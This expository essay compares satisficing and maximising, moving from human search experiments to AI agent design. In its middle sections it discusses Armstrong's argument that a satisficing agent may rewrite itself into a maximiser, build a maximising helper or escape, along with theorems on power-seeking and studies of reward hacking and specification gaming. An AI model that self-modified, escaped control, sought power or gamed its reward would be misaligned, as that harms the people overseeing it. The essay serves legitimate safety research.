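*We Are Optimizers* quotes the philosopher Goldman, who considers it universally acknowledged that an agent should satisfice, or settle for a good enough option, when looking for a better one is unlikely to be worth the further search. He finds the stronger claim, that satisficing can be rational even when it serves no further purpose, "clearly false".

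In an appendix, Simon works out the best threshold for someone selling a house. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days and must accept the last. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000. The seller can work backwards from the last day.

1. On the third day, the seller takes whatever comes, which is $150,000 on average.
2. On the second day, the seller should therefore accept only offers above $150,000. Half of all offers are that high, and they average $175,000. Otherwise the seller waits and expects $150,000. The average of the two is $162,500.
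3. On the first day, the seller should accept only offers above $162,500.

In general, each day's threshold is the price the seller can expect by waiting. This seller is maximising the expected price, though they may look like a satisficer to an observer.

Simon didn't think this made satisficing a kind of maximising in practice. To calculate the thresholds, the seller needs almost complete information about future offers. Real sellers are more likely to start with a high price, see what offers they get and adjust, without calculating any probabilities.

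The problem is worse with several objectives, because the council can work out whether another month of planning is worthwhile only if it can compare the cost of the month with possible gains in speed and coverage. Simon notes that an agent could rank its options by a weighted sum of payoffs and search costs if it could measure both. But he thinks agents generally don't know these costs and have no weights for comparing the components of a payoff. So search costs explain satisficing well when money is the only objective, but they can't explain how an agent without a common scale should set its thresholds.

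### An experiment on search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's model on students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written out in words as a series of three or seven additions and subtractions. A screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, and the students knew how the amounts were distributed. The average was about $4 and the maximum was $35. Since more money is better, the researchers could tell when a student had missed the best option.

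In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the most they could have won.

An observer can't tell from a student's final choice whether the student was satisficing, because the observer can't see which options the student looked at. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, make the more general point that someone may choose a worse option only because they don't know about a better one. In the second experiment, with 76 students, the researchers therefore recorded how choices changed over time. Students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The computer then picked a random moment from the round and counted the student's selection at that moment as their choice, so students had a reason to always keep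 the best option they had found so far selected.

For 68 of the 76 students, the changes fitted a one-by-one search, in which each new selection is worth more than the last. Students tended to keep searching while their selection was below a threshold value and to stop once it was above. Caplin and colleagues estimated this threshold for each type of round.

| Number of options | Missed the best, short sums | Missed the best, long sums | Threshold, short sums | Threshold, long sums |
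|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 47% | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 26% | 59% | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 38% | 81% | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold matched about 86% of students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short, and about 78% when they were long. Stopping at random would have matched 50%. Students who found a high amount right away stopped quickly, which doesn't fit a rule of searching for a fixed time.

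The researchers also considered whether students had looked at every option but miscalculated. The errors would have had to be very large to explain the choices. Even with errors that large, simulated students missed the best option only 44% of the time in the hardest rounds, compared with 81% for the real students.

Search order also affected how well people chose. About 53% of the students in the second experiment generally worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was further down. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) also tracked people's eyes as they made choices under time pressure. Participants were good at choosing the best of the items they had seen, but they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices. The rule they used to stop searching combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

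Caplin and colleagues compared the students' thresholds with the best possible ones. If every option takes the same effort to examine, the best threshold is the one at which the expected gain from examining one more option equals the value of that effort. With the amounts in this experiment, the best threshold for a student who cares only about expected money is about $11 if the effort is worth 25 cents, and about $8.30 if it is worth 50 cents. Longer sums take more effort, so they should lower the threshold, and they did. But the number of options shouldn't affect it, because the expected gain from examining one more is the same whether 5 or 35 remain.

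The students' thresholds rose with the number of options and showed no sign of falling during a round. They should have fallen, because a later change of selection was less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people satisfice by a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many settings, as Simon proposed, and don't recalculate it for each setting.

Money was the only objective in this experiment, so it tests how people stop searching, not how they handle conflicting objectives. *A Satisficing Choice Model* is closer to Simon's case of several components. It models consumers who use a conjunctive rule, under which a product must be acceptable on every attribute. These consumers may choose differently if they see the products in a different order.

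Even with one objective, thresholds that rise with the number of options can violate menu consistency. Suppose a student with the estimated thresholds for short sums sees ten options, the first worth $12 and the second $16. The threshold is $9.54, so the student takes the $12. If the experimenter adds thirty worthless options at the bottom of the screen, the threshold rises to $15.54, so the student passes over the $12 and takes the $16.

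## Does an agent that aims for good enough stay that way?

Some AI safety researchers are interested in satisficing because an agent that stops at good enough seems less likely to do something extreme. But a software agent may be able to rewrite itself as a maximiser, which never settles for good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that doing so is often the easiest way for the agent to reach its target.

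One example is an agent that makes paperclips and is content once it expects to have nine. It could stop when it was 90% sure that it had made ten, because its expected total would then be at least nine.

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So the expected number of paperclips is at least as high if the agent is a maximiser, other things being equal.
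2. If the satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, it can also meet the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self.
3. The strategy may be complicated, but an agent that can edit its own program may find it simple to become a maximiser.

Armstrong allows for an exception when other agents punish maximisers. Otherwise, he thinks we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless someone has programmed them exceedingly well to avoid this shortcut.

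The first two steps show only that becoming a maximiser is good enough. If the agent would also meet its target by staying as it is, it has no reason to change, unless it looks for the easiest method. When a commenter raised this objection, Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not meet the target.

### The game show

Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which an agent that aims for good enough doesn't stay that way. Sally has a target of 9 expected paperclips and is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, he offers her 10.

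Sally knows that if she wins, she will take the 9 paperclips, because that meets her target. If she stays a satisficer, she therefore expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. So Sally meets her target only if she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

The example works only for a narrow range of targets. Sally could stay as she is if her target were 8.5 or lower, and even a maximiser would miss a target above 9.

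Sally's problem is inconsistency over time, which also affected the council that applied fixed thresholds to expected scores. She wants to turn down the first prize now, but she won't want to when the host offers it. She needs only a way to stick to her plan, not a new personality. Commenters pointed out that an agent would not have to rewrite itself if it chose a whole strategy at the start and kept to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would often behave like a maximiser already. That is true when only the best strategy meets the target, as in Sally's case. But with a target of 8.5, such an agent could plan to accept either prize.

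### Three kinds of satisficer

The discussion of Armstrong's post conflates three agents that can behave very differently. The first accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a target. The second maximises a capped utility, which stops rising at the target. The third maximises the probability of reaching the target. Suppose each has a target of nine paperclips and the following options.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, capped at 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
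|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 50% chance of 9, otherwise none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 1% chance of 1,000, otherwise none | 10 | 0.09 | 1% |

The agent that settles for an expected value of at least 9 accepts only the long shot. The agent with the capped utility takes the 8, and the agent that maximises its chance of reaching 9 takes the 50% gamble.

Armstrong's argument applies only to the agent that settles for a level of expected utility. The other two already maximise expected utility, and neither has a reason to start maximising paperclips. On the game show, the capped agent expects 8.5 whichever prize it would take, and the third agent has a 50% chance of reaching nine. Either would do worse by its own standards if it became a paperclip maximiser and took the long shot. Armstrong accepted the distinction and said that one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser,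 while the other already is one.

An agent with a capped utility may still go to extremes, however. Armstrong notes that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already has, since any doubt about the ninth lowers its expected utility. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) similarly note that software that learns from a single reward still has an incentive to maximise it if the utility keeps rising with the reward, even at a slowing rate. They suggest a utility that falls once the agent has enough, such as −|ω − R|, where R is the total reward and ω is the target. This would discourage an agent from gathering more of a shared resource than it needs. But the agent would still be maximising how close it gets to the target, so it might go to great lengths to check its total.

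Another possible repair is to require the first kind of satisficer to keep its expected utility above the target once it gets there. Armstrong objected that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expected utility would never fall without new information.

### What a target leaves open

When Armstrong restated his worry in 2015, he had come to think that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. A satisficer's target doesn't require it to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal, though people imagine that it will.

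He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of paperclips, or of almost anything else, as long as the button still got pressed. It could escape, send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All of these options meet the target, so the agent's design gives it no reason to prefer the harmless first one.

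This objection is more convincing than the original because it doesn't depend on the agent wanting to change. Becoming a maximiser is one of many things a satisficer may do. It needn't even change itself. A commenter on the 2011 post observed that it could build a maximising assistant that carried on after the satisficer was satisfied.

The council had a mild form of the same problem when plans C and G both met its thresholds and it built whichever the planners presented first. The worst possible result was a slower bus. An agent with many more options could do much more damage while meeting its target, so the designer has to prevent that damage by some means other than the target.

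### Several targets at once

One commenter thought Armstrong's argument fails for an agent with several targets, because maximising one thing could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that the agent can combine its targets into one. If it wants E[U₁] > N₁ and E[U₂] > N₂, it can define a utility U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), the lower of the two margins by which it beats its targets, and aim for E[U₃] > 0.

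Armstrong's test is stricter than requiring an option to meet both original targets. Suppose a fair coin gives margins of (+2, −1) on heads and (−1, +2) on tails. The expected margin on each objective is 0.5, so the coin toss meets both targets. But the lower margin is −1 however the coin lands, so E[U₃] is −1 and the coin toss fails Armstrong's test. Any option that passes his test also meets both targets, because the expected value of the lower margin can never exceed either expected margin.

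An exact reduction would calculate both expected margins first and then take the lower one, as Northam did with its scores. This matters to Armstrong's argument because Northam's rule is inconsistent over time.

Suppose a town in Northam's position wants expected scores of at least 4.5 on both speed and coverage. Building A on heads and B on tails would meet both targets. But if the town became an agent that always maximised the lower expected margin, it would switch to C after the toss, as Northam did, and miss both. It would do better to become an averaging council with equal weights, which would carry out the plan. So an agent with several targets may still be able to meet them by becoming the right kind of maximiser.

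The commenter also suggested that an agent with hundreds of targets might be safer, even if it maximised its lowest margin, because anything its designers forgot would be more likely to be connected to one of the targets. This is plausible for some omissions, but not guaranteed. Armstrong thought that combining many utilities was sensible, but saw no benefit in then making the agent satisfice.

### Choosing at random among good outcomes

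Alexander Turner argued in 2021 that even a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes would tend to gain power. Turner and Tadepalli developed the argument for a wide range of agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They use "power" to mean, roughly, the ability to reach many different future states.

A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man has three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so a maximiser survives in the other four.

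Suppose a satisficer has a threshold of 5 and picks at random between the two acceptable outcomes. Death is acceptable in four of the six orders, and the satisficer picks it half the time in each of those four. On average it dies a third of the time, as the maximiser does. It survives more often than not because two of the three outcomes require survival. The tendency to survive would be far stronger if a thousand outcomes required survival and only one didn't.

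Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its goal can switch it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that if each goal that leads the agent to a small set of outcomes has n variants that lead it to a larger set, and no two of those goals share a variant, then at least n times as many possible goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. They also show that any decision rule determined by the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable.

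Simon's satisficer, which takes the first acceptable option it finds, differs because its choice also depends on the sequence in which it considers options. If it always considers death first, it dies in four of the six orders. Dying is a bad outcome for Pac-Man, but the example shows that a designer can steer an agent away from power using something other than utility.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that act at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination, and only the second requires staying on the road. For the theorem to apply, an agent must also be able to reach the larger set of outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to its reward will make it explore the others.

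A tendency across all the rearrangements of a goal is also weak evidence about the goal a designer actually chooses, since designers don't pick goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much such theorems can tell us about whether artificial intelligence poses an existential risk.

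### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, an agent that chooses at random but favours ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and samples one from the top part of the distribution. A 0.1-quantiliser samples from the top 10%.

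A q-quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. So if every action does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for a 0.1-quantiliser. Taylor showed that quantilising gets the most expected utility of any strategy that keeps this limit.

MIRI presents quantilisation as a possible answer to the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If a person would build one with a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser would do so with a probability of at most one in ten thousand, however much expected utility it offered. But this limit depends on the base distribution, so if people often do something dangerous, the quantiliser may too.

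The protection can also disappear when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten steps in a row, and a person has a 10% chance of taking each one, so the chance of taking all ten is one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantiliser that decides one step at a time may be certain to take every step, if each one is in the top 10%. It could avoid this by sampling whole plans, but it would need a base distribution over whole plans. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

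In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asked when a quantiliser has the best guarantee. He divided an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. He assumed that the people who demonstrate the task lose at most k on average through the implicit reward.

- If the implicit reward has an upper limit but may be arbitrarily bad, quantilising has the best guarantee. If the upper limit is zero, the quantiliser loses at most k/q.
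- If the implicit reward has a lower limit but may be arbitrarily good, either maximising the explicit reward or imitating the demonstrators has the best guarantee.
- If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Unexpected benefits cause trouble because they can offset harms in the average. Suppose people take each of two actions half the time, and the implicit reward is +100 for one and −100 for the other. Their average implicit reward is zero. But if the harmful action has the higher explicit reward, a 0.5-quantiliser always takes it.

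Carey also tested quantilisers on three tasks in which the explicit reward was misleading. In one, software controlled a hopping robot and got a reward for leaning forward, although the intended task was to hop forward without falling. In another, a car between two hills got a reward for being further to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

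In all three tasks, the agents that maximised the explicit reward exploited it and did badly on the true one. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than these agents. The strictest quantiliser, which copied the top 1% of demonstrations, also did much better than simple imitation on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on pinball, the only task for which the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey notes that the software only approximated a true quantiliser, since it had to learn from a limited set of demonstrations.

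In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI described quantilisers as "a cool idea" but said that how to train one was still an open problem.

### Taking the best of several samples

Engineers already use a close relative of quantilising, called best-of-N. They have a model produce N candidates, score each one and take the highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N candidates, so best-of-N is at most N times as likely to give any particular answer as a single sample from the model. It therefore has the same limit on hidden costs as a quantiliser with q = 1/N, and that limit also weakens as N grows.

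*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true quality may change as selection gets stricter. It may keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise to a threshold and then fall. In the last case, which the paper calls reward hacking, selecting beyond the threshold distorts the model's output without improving it. As a remedy, the paper proposes balancing a high score against staying close to the original model.

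*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that choose actions from images and instructions. As the number of candidate actions grows, the one with the highest score is more likely to have been scored too high. The paper considers spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, which earlier work found to reduce reward hacking in language models. An agent that settles for one of the better options, instead of the apparent best, may therefore do better by the standard its designers care about. Slote's critics didn't consider this reason to satisfice, because Moe, the house seller, knew exactly what each offer was worth.

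### Agents with aspirations

Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have designed agents that don't maximise their main goal at any point. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes one that handles several measures at once. Its designer specifies an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable expected totals for those measures. The agent might have to buy, for example, ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. It never combines the measures into a single score, and it doesn't assume that more of any of them is better.

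At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, by any rule the designer likes, and a few others that would move the expected totals in different directions.
2. It gives each candidate its own aspiration, by shifting and, if necessary, shrinking the current one until the agent could achieve it after taking that action.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the overall expected totals within the current aspiration, and makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
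4. It draws an action at random with these probabilities, observes what happens and sets a new aspiration for the state it has reached.

Suppose there is only one measure, and the aspiration is an expected total of exactly 5. The freely chosen action can lead to totals between 7 and 9, so the agent gives it an aspiration of 7. The agent also finds an action that can lead to totals between 0 and 3, and gives it an aspiration of 3. Taking each action with 50% probability gives an expected total of 5. If the agent draws the first action, it then aims for 7.

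Remembering its new aspiration lets the agent choose resolutely and so avoid Sally's problem. If Sally were such an agent with an aspiration of 9, she would aim for 10 after winning the toss and 8 after losing it, so she would turn down the first prize without rewriting herself. A council with this design could also toss a coin between A and B to get at least 4 on each objective in expectation, and still be content to build A if the coin landed heads.

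Dima and colleagues prove that the agent fulfils any aspiration that is achievable at the start. The number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The agent also needs a set of reference policies to work out what it can achieve. The researchers could not prove how long it takes to find these policies, but in experiments in small random environments the time seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of measures.

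An agent with a single measure and an aspiration of "at least this much" starts out as a satisficer. But its aspirations can shrink as it goes along, and a later one may exclude the highest achievable total. The agent then avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. This is the opposite of what Armstrong predicted, although it happens because the algorithm shrinks the aspirations, not because the agent considers rewriting itself and decides against it.

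Armstrong's 2015 objection still applies, because many actions can fulfil the same aspiration. Dima and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since it lets the designer use safety criteria to choose among those actions. The agent might favour actions that resemble a trusted policy, or avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against maximising or minimising any of these safety measures, for the same reason they avoid maximising the main goal. They recommend that the agent choose at random, with higher probabilities for safer actions.

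The safety measures are heuristics, and the proof doesn't cover side effects that nobody measured. The proof also assumes that the agent has a complete model of a finite environment in which it can never return to an earlier state. An agent that doesn't treat more as better will sometimes choose a dominated option. That is reasonable when the goal is ten pieces of fruit, but it is a problem for a council that always wants more speed and more coverage.

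### A target that is out of reach

Unlike an agent with a complete model, one that learns by trial and error can't check whether its target is achievable before it starts. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learner of this kind. The learner values each action by subtracting the target from the action's average reward, then multiplying the result by the share of past trials in which it took that action.

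Suppose two actions have average rewards of 6 and 4, and the target is 5. Once the learner has taken the better action in 80% of its trials, it values that action at 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.8 and the other at 0.2 × (4 − 5) = −0.2, so it keeps choosing the better one. If the target is 10, both actions fall short. Taking either action more often now makes its value more negative, which pushes the learner towards the other. The two values are equal when the learner takes the better action 60% of the time, because 0.6 × (6 − 10) = 0.4 × (4 − 10) = −2.4.

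The learner therefore keeps switching and averages a reward of 5.2 when it could have had 6. The paper finds that exploration doesn't settle when the target is too high, and examines what happens if the learner adjusts the target based on experience, as Simon proposed. A commenter on Armstrong's post had suggested that a satisficer below its target could make the same decisions as a maximiser. This learner does worse than a maximiser because it keeps looking for an option that meets its target, and there isn't one.

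## How can an agent with several goals be designed?

Suppose the council leaves the choice of bus network to software. The software's designer must decide what it will do when speed and coverage conflict. The table shows six designs and what each would do with plans A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4).

| Design | Example of a rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Maximise 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × coverage | Builds A |
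| A threshold as a constraint | Require coverage of at least 4, then maximise speed | Builds C |
| Strict priority | Maximise coverage, and use speed only to break ties | Builds B |
| Favouring the worst-served objective | Maximise the lower of the two scores | Builds C |
| Many policies | Remove the dominated plans and show a person the rest | Shows A, B and C |
| Several weightings | Build a plan only if it is best with speed weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | Asks a person to choose between A and B |

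A quantiliser, which samples from its better actions instead of taking the best, would still need a rule of this kind to rank them.

### Fixed weights on a declared scale

An agent with fixed weights for its goals chooses coherently and always has an answer, which matters when it has no time to ask anyone. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of self-driving cars. At every time step, the planning software scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy efficiency, then adds up the weighted scores and picks the path with the best total.

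Engineers set these weights by running test scenarios. Much of the research on such planners examines how sensitive they are to the weights and which weights work reliably across driving conditions. Wang notes that nobody claims the weights express a defensible view of how drivers and pedestrians should share the risks, although some ethicists think how to share them is the most important moral question about self-driving cars.

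Weights that work in tests can fail elsewhere. Eckersley makes this point about a weighted sum of total and average wellbeing in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Suppose, for example, that a designer gives 1 point for every billion units of total wellbeing and 8 points for every unit of average wellbeing. For eight billion people with an average of 5, each measure contributes 40 points. For 800 billion people with an average of 1, the total contributes 800 points and the average only 8. The software would favour the larger, much less happy population, although its designer wanted both measures to matter.

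If a designer declares the weights and the scale, other people can at least dispute them, though they may also dispute whether any single set of weights is right. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Ruth Chang described how designers choose weights, look at a sample of the results and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. She objected that this assumes one option is always better than the other or equally good, which excludes options that are on a par.

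### Thresholds and priorities

If the software must build the fastest plan with coverage of at least 4, it builds C, which no fixed weights would select. The designer doesn't have to say how much coverage a point of speed is worth. If no plan reaches the threshold, the software can build the one that comes closest.

However, a tiny shortfall in coverage can rule out a much faster plan. The software rejects a plan at (9, 3.9) in favour of C, although the rejected plan is more than twice as fast and covers almost as much. It would also give up any amount of coverage above the threshold for the slightest gain in speed, so it prefers (4.1, 4) to (4, 9). If the threshold applies to expected scores, the software may also abandon a good plan halfway, as the space trader did.

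Giving one objective strict priority removes the threshold, but also most of the lower objective's influence. Software that puts coverage first prefers (0, 10.1) to (10, 10), giving up 10 on the other objective to gain 0.1 in coverage. Wang accepts that a strict order leaves no hard choices, but points out that few people working on AI alignment favour such an order.

One proposed rule for allocating donated livers, for example, ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. If urgency had strict priority, a slightly sicker patient on the other side of the country would always come first, even though a longer journey puts the organ at greater risk.

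Designers can combine a strict priority with a threshold by giving an objective priority only until it is met to a set level. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a reward that depends only on the current state and action generally can't express a strict priority or this combination, so the designer needs an algorithm that keeps the objectives separate.

### Favouring the worst-served objective

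Maximising the lowest score also selects C, but this rule ignores all the other scores, so it would reject (100, 3.9) in favour of C. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas point out that an agent following this rule with dozens of objectives will usually do nothing, because almost any action will make at least one objective slightly worse.

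They looked for a compromise between this rule and a plain sum. Their agents pass each objective's score x through a curve and then add up the results. They tested four versions:

- SFELLA uses ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses.
- ELA uses 1 − e^(−x) for both.
- LELA uses 1 − e^(−x) + x for both.
- SEBA leaves performance scores as they are. It replaces alignment scores, which are never above zero, with −x².

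The curves make losses count for more than gains. Under SFELLA, for example, a gain of 3 is worth about 1.4 and a loss of 3 is worth about −19. Plan A totals 2.4 under SFELLA and plan C totals 3.2, so SFELLA selects C, as does ELA. LELA is closer to a plain sum and gives A 11 and C about 10, so it selects A.

These rules avoid a sharp threshold, but the designer must choose a zero as well as a scale. If a planner added 100 to every score, a council using fixed weights would make the same choice, but under SFELLA, A would score 9.32 and C 9.31, so the software would switch to A. Smith and colleagues set zero at the result of doing nothing, which is a natural choice for many tasks but makes the decision depend on what happens by default.

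They also applied the curves to each objective's expected total rather than to each possible outcome, so their agents can make Northam's mistake. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (5, 5), which give a SFELLA total of 3.6, higher than C's 3.2. If the coin lands on A, the total falls to 2.4 and the agent would rather build C.

### An experiment in four small worlds

Smith and colleagues tested their rules in four simple grid worlds. Each world has one reward for performance and another for alignment, which here means avoiding unwanted side effects.

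- In Breakable Bottles, the agent must deliver two bottles along a corridor. It can carry both at once, but may then drop one, which breaks and costs 50 points.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved from later. Each wall that the box touches at the end costs 25 points.
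- In Doors, the agent can walk around in 10 moves, go straight through the doors in 6 and leave them open, or close them behind it and take 8. Leaving a door open costs 10 points.

The researchers compared their four rules with a method by Vamplew and colleagues that prioritizes alignment up to a threshold. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes with the original rewards. They then repeated the test with either the performance or the alignment reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, which made nine versions of each world, including the original.

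By the end of training, the best new rule and the threshold method performed about equally well. The researchers therefore compared average scores during training, when mistakes are common. With the original rewards, the averages were as follows.

| World | ELA | LELA | SEBA | SFELLA | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 4.61 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 18.07 | 29.55 | 28.94 | 27.44 | 26.40 |
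| Sokoban | 10.55 | −14.97 | −15.35 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
| Doors | 3.20 | 8.63 | −0.56 | 4.31 | 4.51 |

No rule was best everywhere, but SFELLA scored higher than the threshold method in 23 of the 36 versions, often by a small margin. It also did well with larger performance rewards. When these were 100 times as large, it averaged 5.38 in Breakable Bottles, compared with 2.04 for the threshold method and −16.27 for ELA.

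SFELLA performed worse when the alignment reward was 100 times as large. Its average fell to −4.33 in Breakable Bottles and to 2.97 in Sokoban, where the threshold method still averaged 10.67. When the alignment reward was a hundredth of its original size, all five methods averaged about −15 in Sokoban. So a designer who uses a curve must still choose a sensible scale. Smith and colleagues designed their curve for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in these worlds varied much more widely.

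The paper states that the threshold method did worse than all the others at every scale in Breakable Bottles, but its own figures show that LELA and SEBA did worse with the original rewards. The figures do support the narrower claim that SFELLA did better than the threshold method in seven of the nine versions of that world.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers scored every agent by a weighted sum, which they describe as arbitrary, in which a unit of alignment was worth between 10 and 50 units of performance. The experiment therefore shows how well each rule learned a trade-off fixed in advance. It doesn't show that the rules find better trade-offs when nobody knows the weights. It also didn't include an agent that simply maximised the same weighted sum.

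### Letting a person choose the policy

A designer can also wait to set weights until people have seen what different policies would do. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it increases transport time and cost. The researchers used patient records to simulate hundreds of allocation rules, and for each rule they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how sick the recipients were.

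They then plotted the results to show which rules were dominated and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Nobody had to say in advance how many miles of transport a fairer system was worth. A person choosing from such a plot can also pick a compromise like C, even if no weighted sum of the results would select it. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, software can apply it to every new liver, so two similar cases get the same treatment.

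This works because policymakers can spend months choosing a rule that will apply to thousands of cases, but a driver couldn't study a Pareto front at every time step. The front also tends to grow with the number of objectives, since an option that was dominated before may be better on the new objective. A person may then face hundreds of policies with no help in choosing among them.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

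Wang argues that current AI agents can't tell which of the remaining choices are hard, meaning choices between incommensurable options. Wang applies this argument to both of the usual ways to optimise several objectives.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum gives every option a number, so it cannot represent two options that are not equally good when neither is better. An agent that computes a Pareto front has the opposite problem, because it treats easy and hard choices alike. In Wang's example, an agent must choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If eating cake is one of its objectives, neither option dominates the other, yet nobody would find the choice hard. The front can also include two equally good options.

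Wang thinks this causes three problems for people who want AI agents to share human values.

- Many human values have no exact exchange rate. Even if every expert agreed that a range of weights was reasonable, an agent with one set of weights would find choices easy that the experts agreed were hard.
- People may not trust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. If the student had chosen without difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him.
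- Developers often train agents on people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking about it. The choice looks the same in the data.

The problem with training data seems the most serious, because it can lead an agent to act on preferences that nobody has. The worry about trust is weaker. Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices, and that the difference between people and machines is not a problem in itself. But Wang thinks this difference matters more for AI agents because they do a wider range of tasks with less supervision.

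### Keeping several weightings

Wang proposes giving the agent several sets of weights. If the same option ranks highest under every set, the agent prefers it. If two options score equally under every set, the agent is indifferent between them. If different options rank highest under different sets, the agent treats the choice as hard. This is close to Levi's idea of keeping every weighting that the agent hasn't ruled out. Wang, however, takes it from a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the weightings to jurors inside one person's head.

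The table compares this design with an equally weighted sum and a Pareto front. The several weightings give speed 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Options | Equal weights | Pareto front | Several weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (4, 4) and D (3, 4) | C is better | Keeps C | C is better |
| A (10, 0) and a poor local plan (0, 1) | A is better | Keeps both | A is better |
| A (10, 0) and B (0, 10) | Equally good | Keeps both | Hard choice |
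| An improved A (10.5, 0) and B (0, 10) | Improved A is better | Keeps both | Hard choice |

Only the design with several weightings passes the small-improvement test while still treating the second choice as easy. Each weighting is an ordinary optimiser, so an agent built from optimisers can recognise a hard choice. Current agents can't because they reduce everything to one score or one Pareto front.

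Wang doesn't test the design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single set of weights. It also shares a limitation of Levi's theory. None of the weightings ranks C, the compromise, first when A and B are available, so the agent would ask the council to choose between A and B and never mention C. The designer could add balance as a third objective, or show the council the whole Pareto front whenever the weightings favour different plans.

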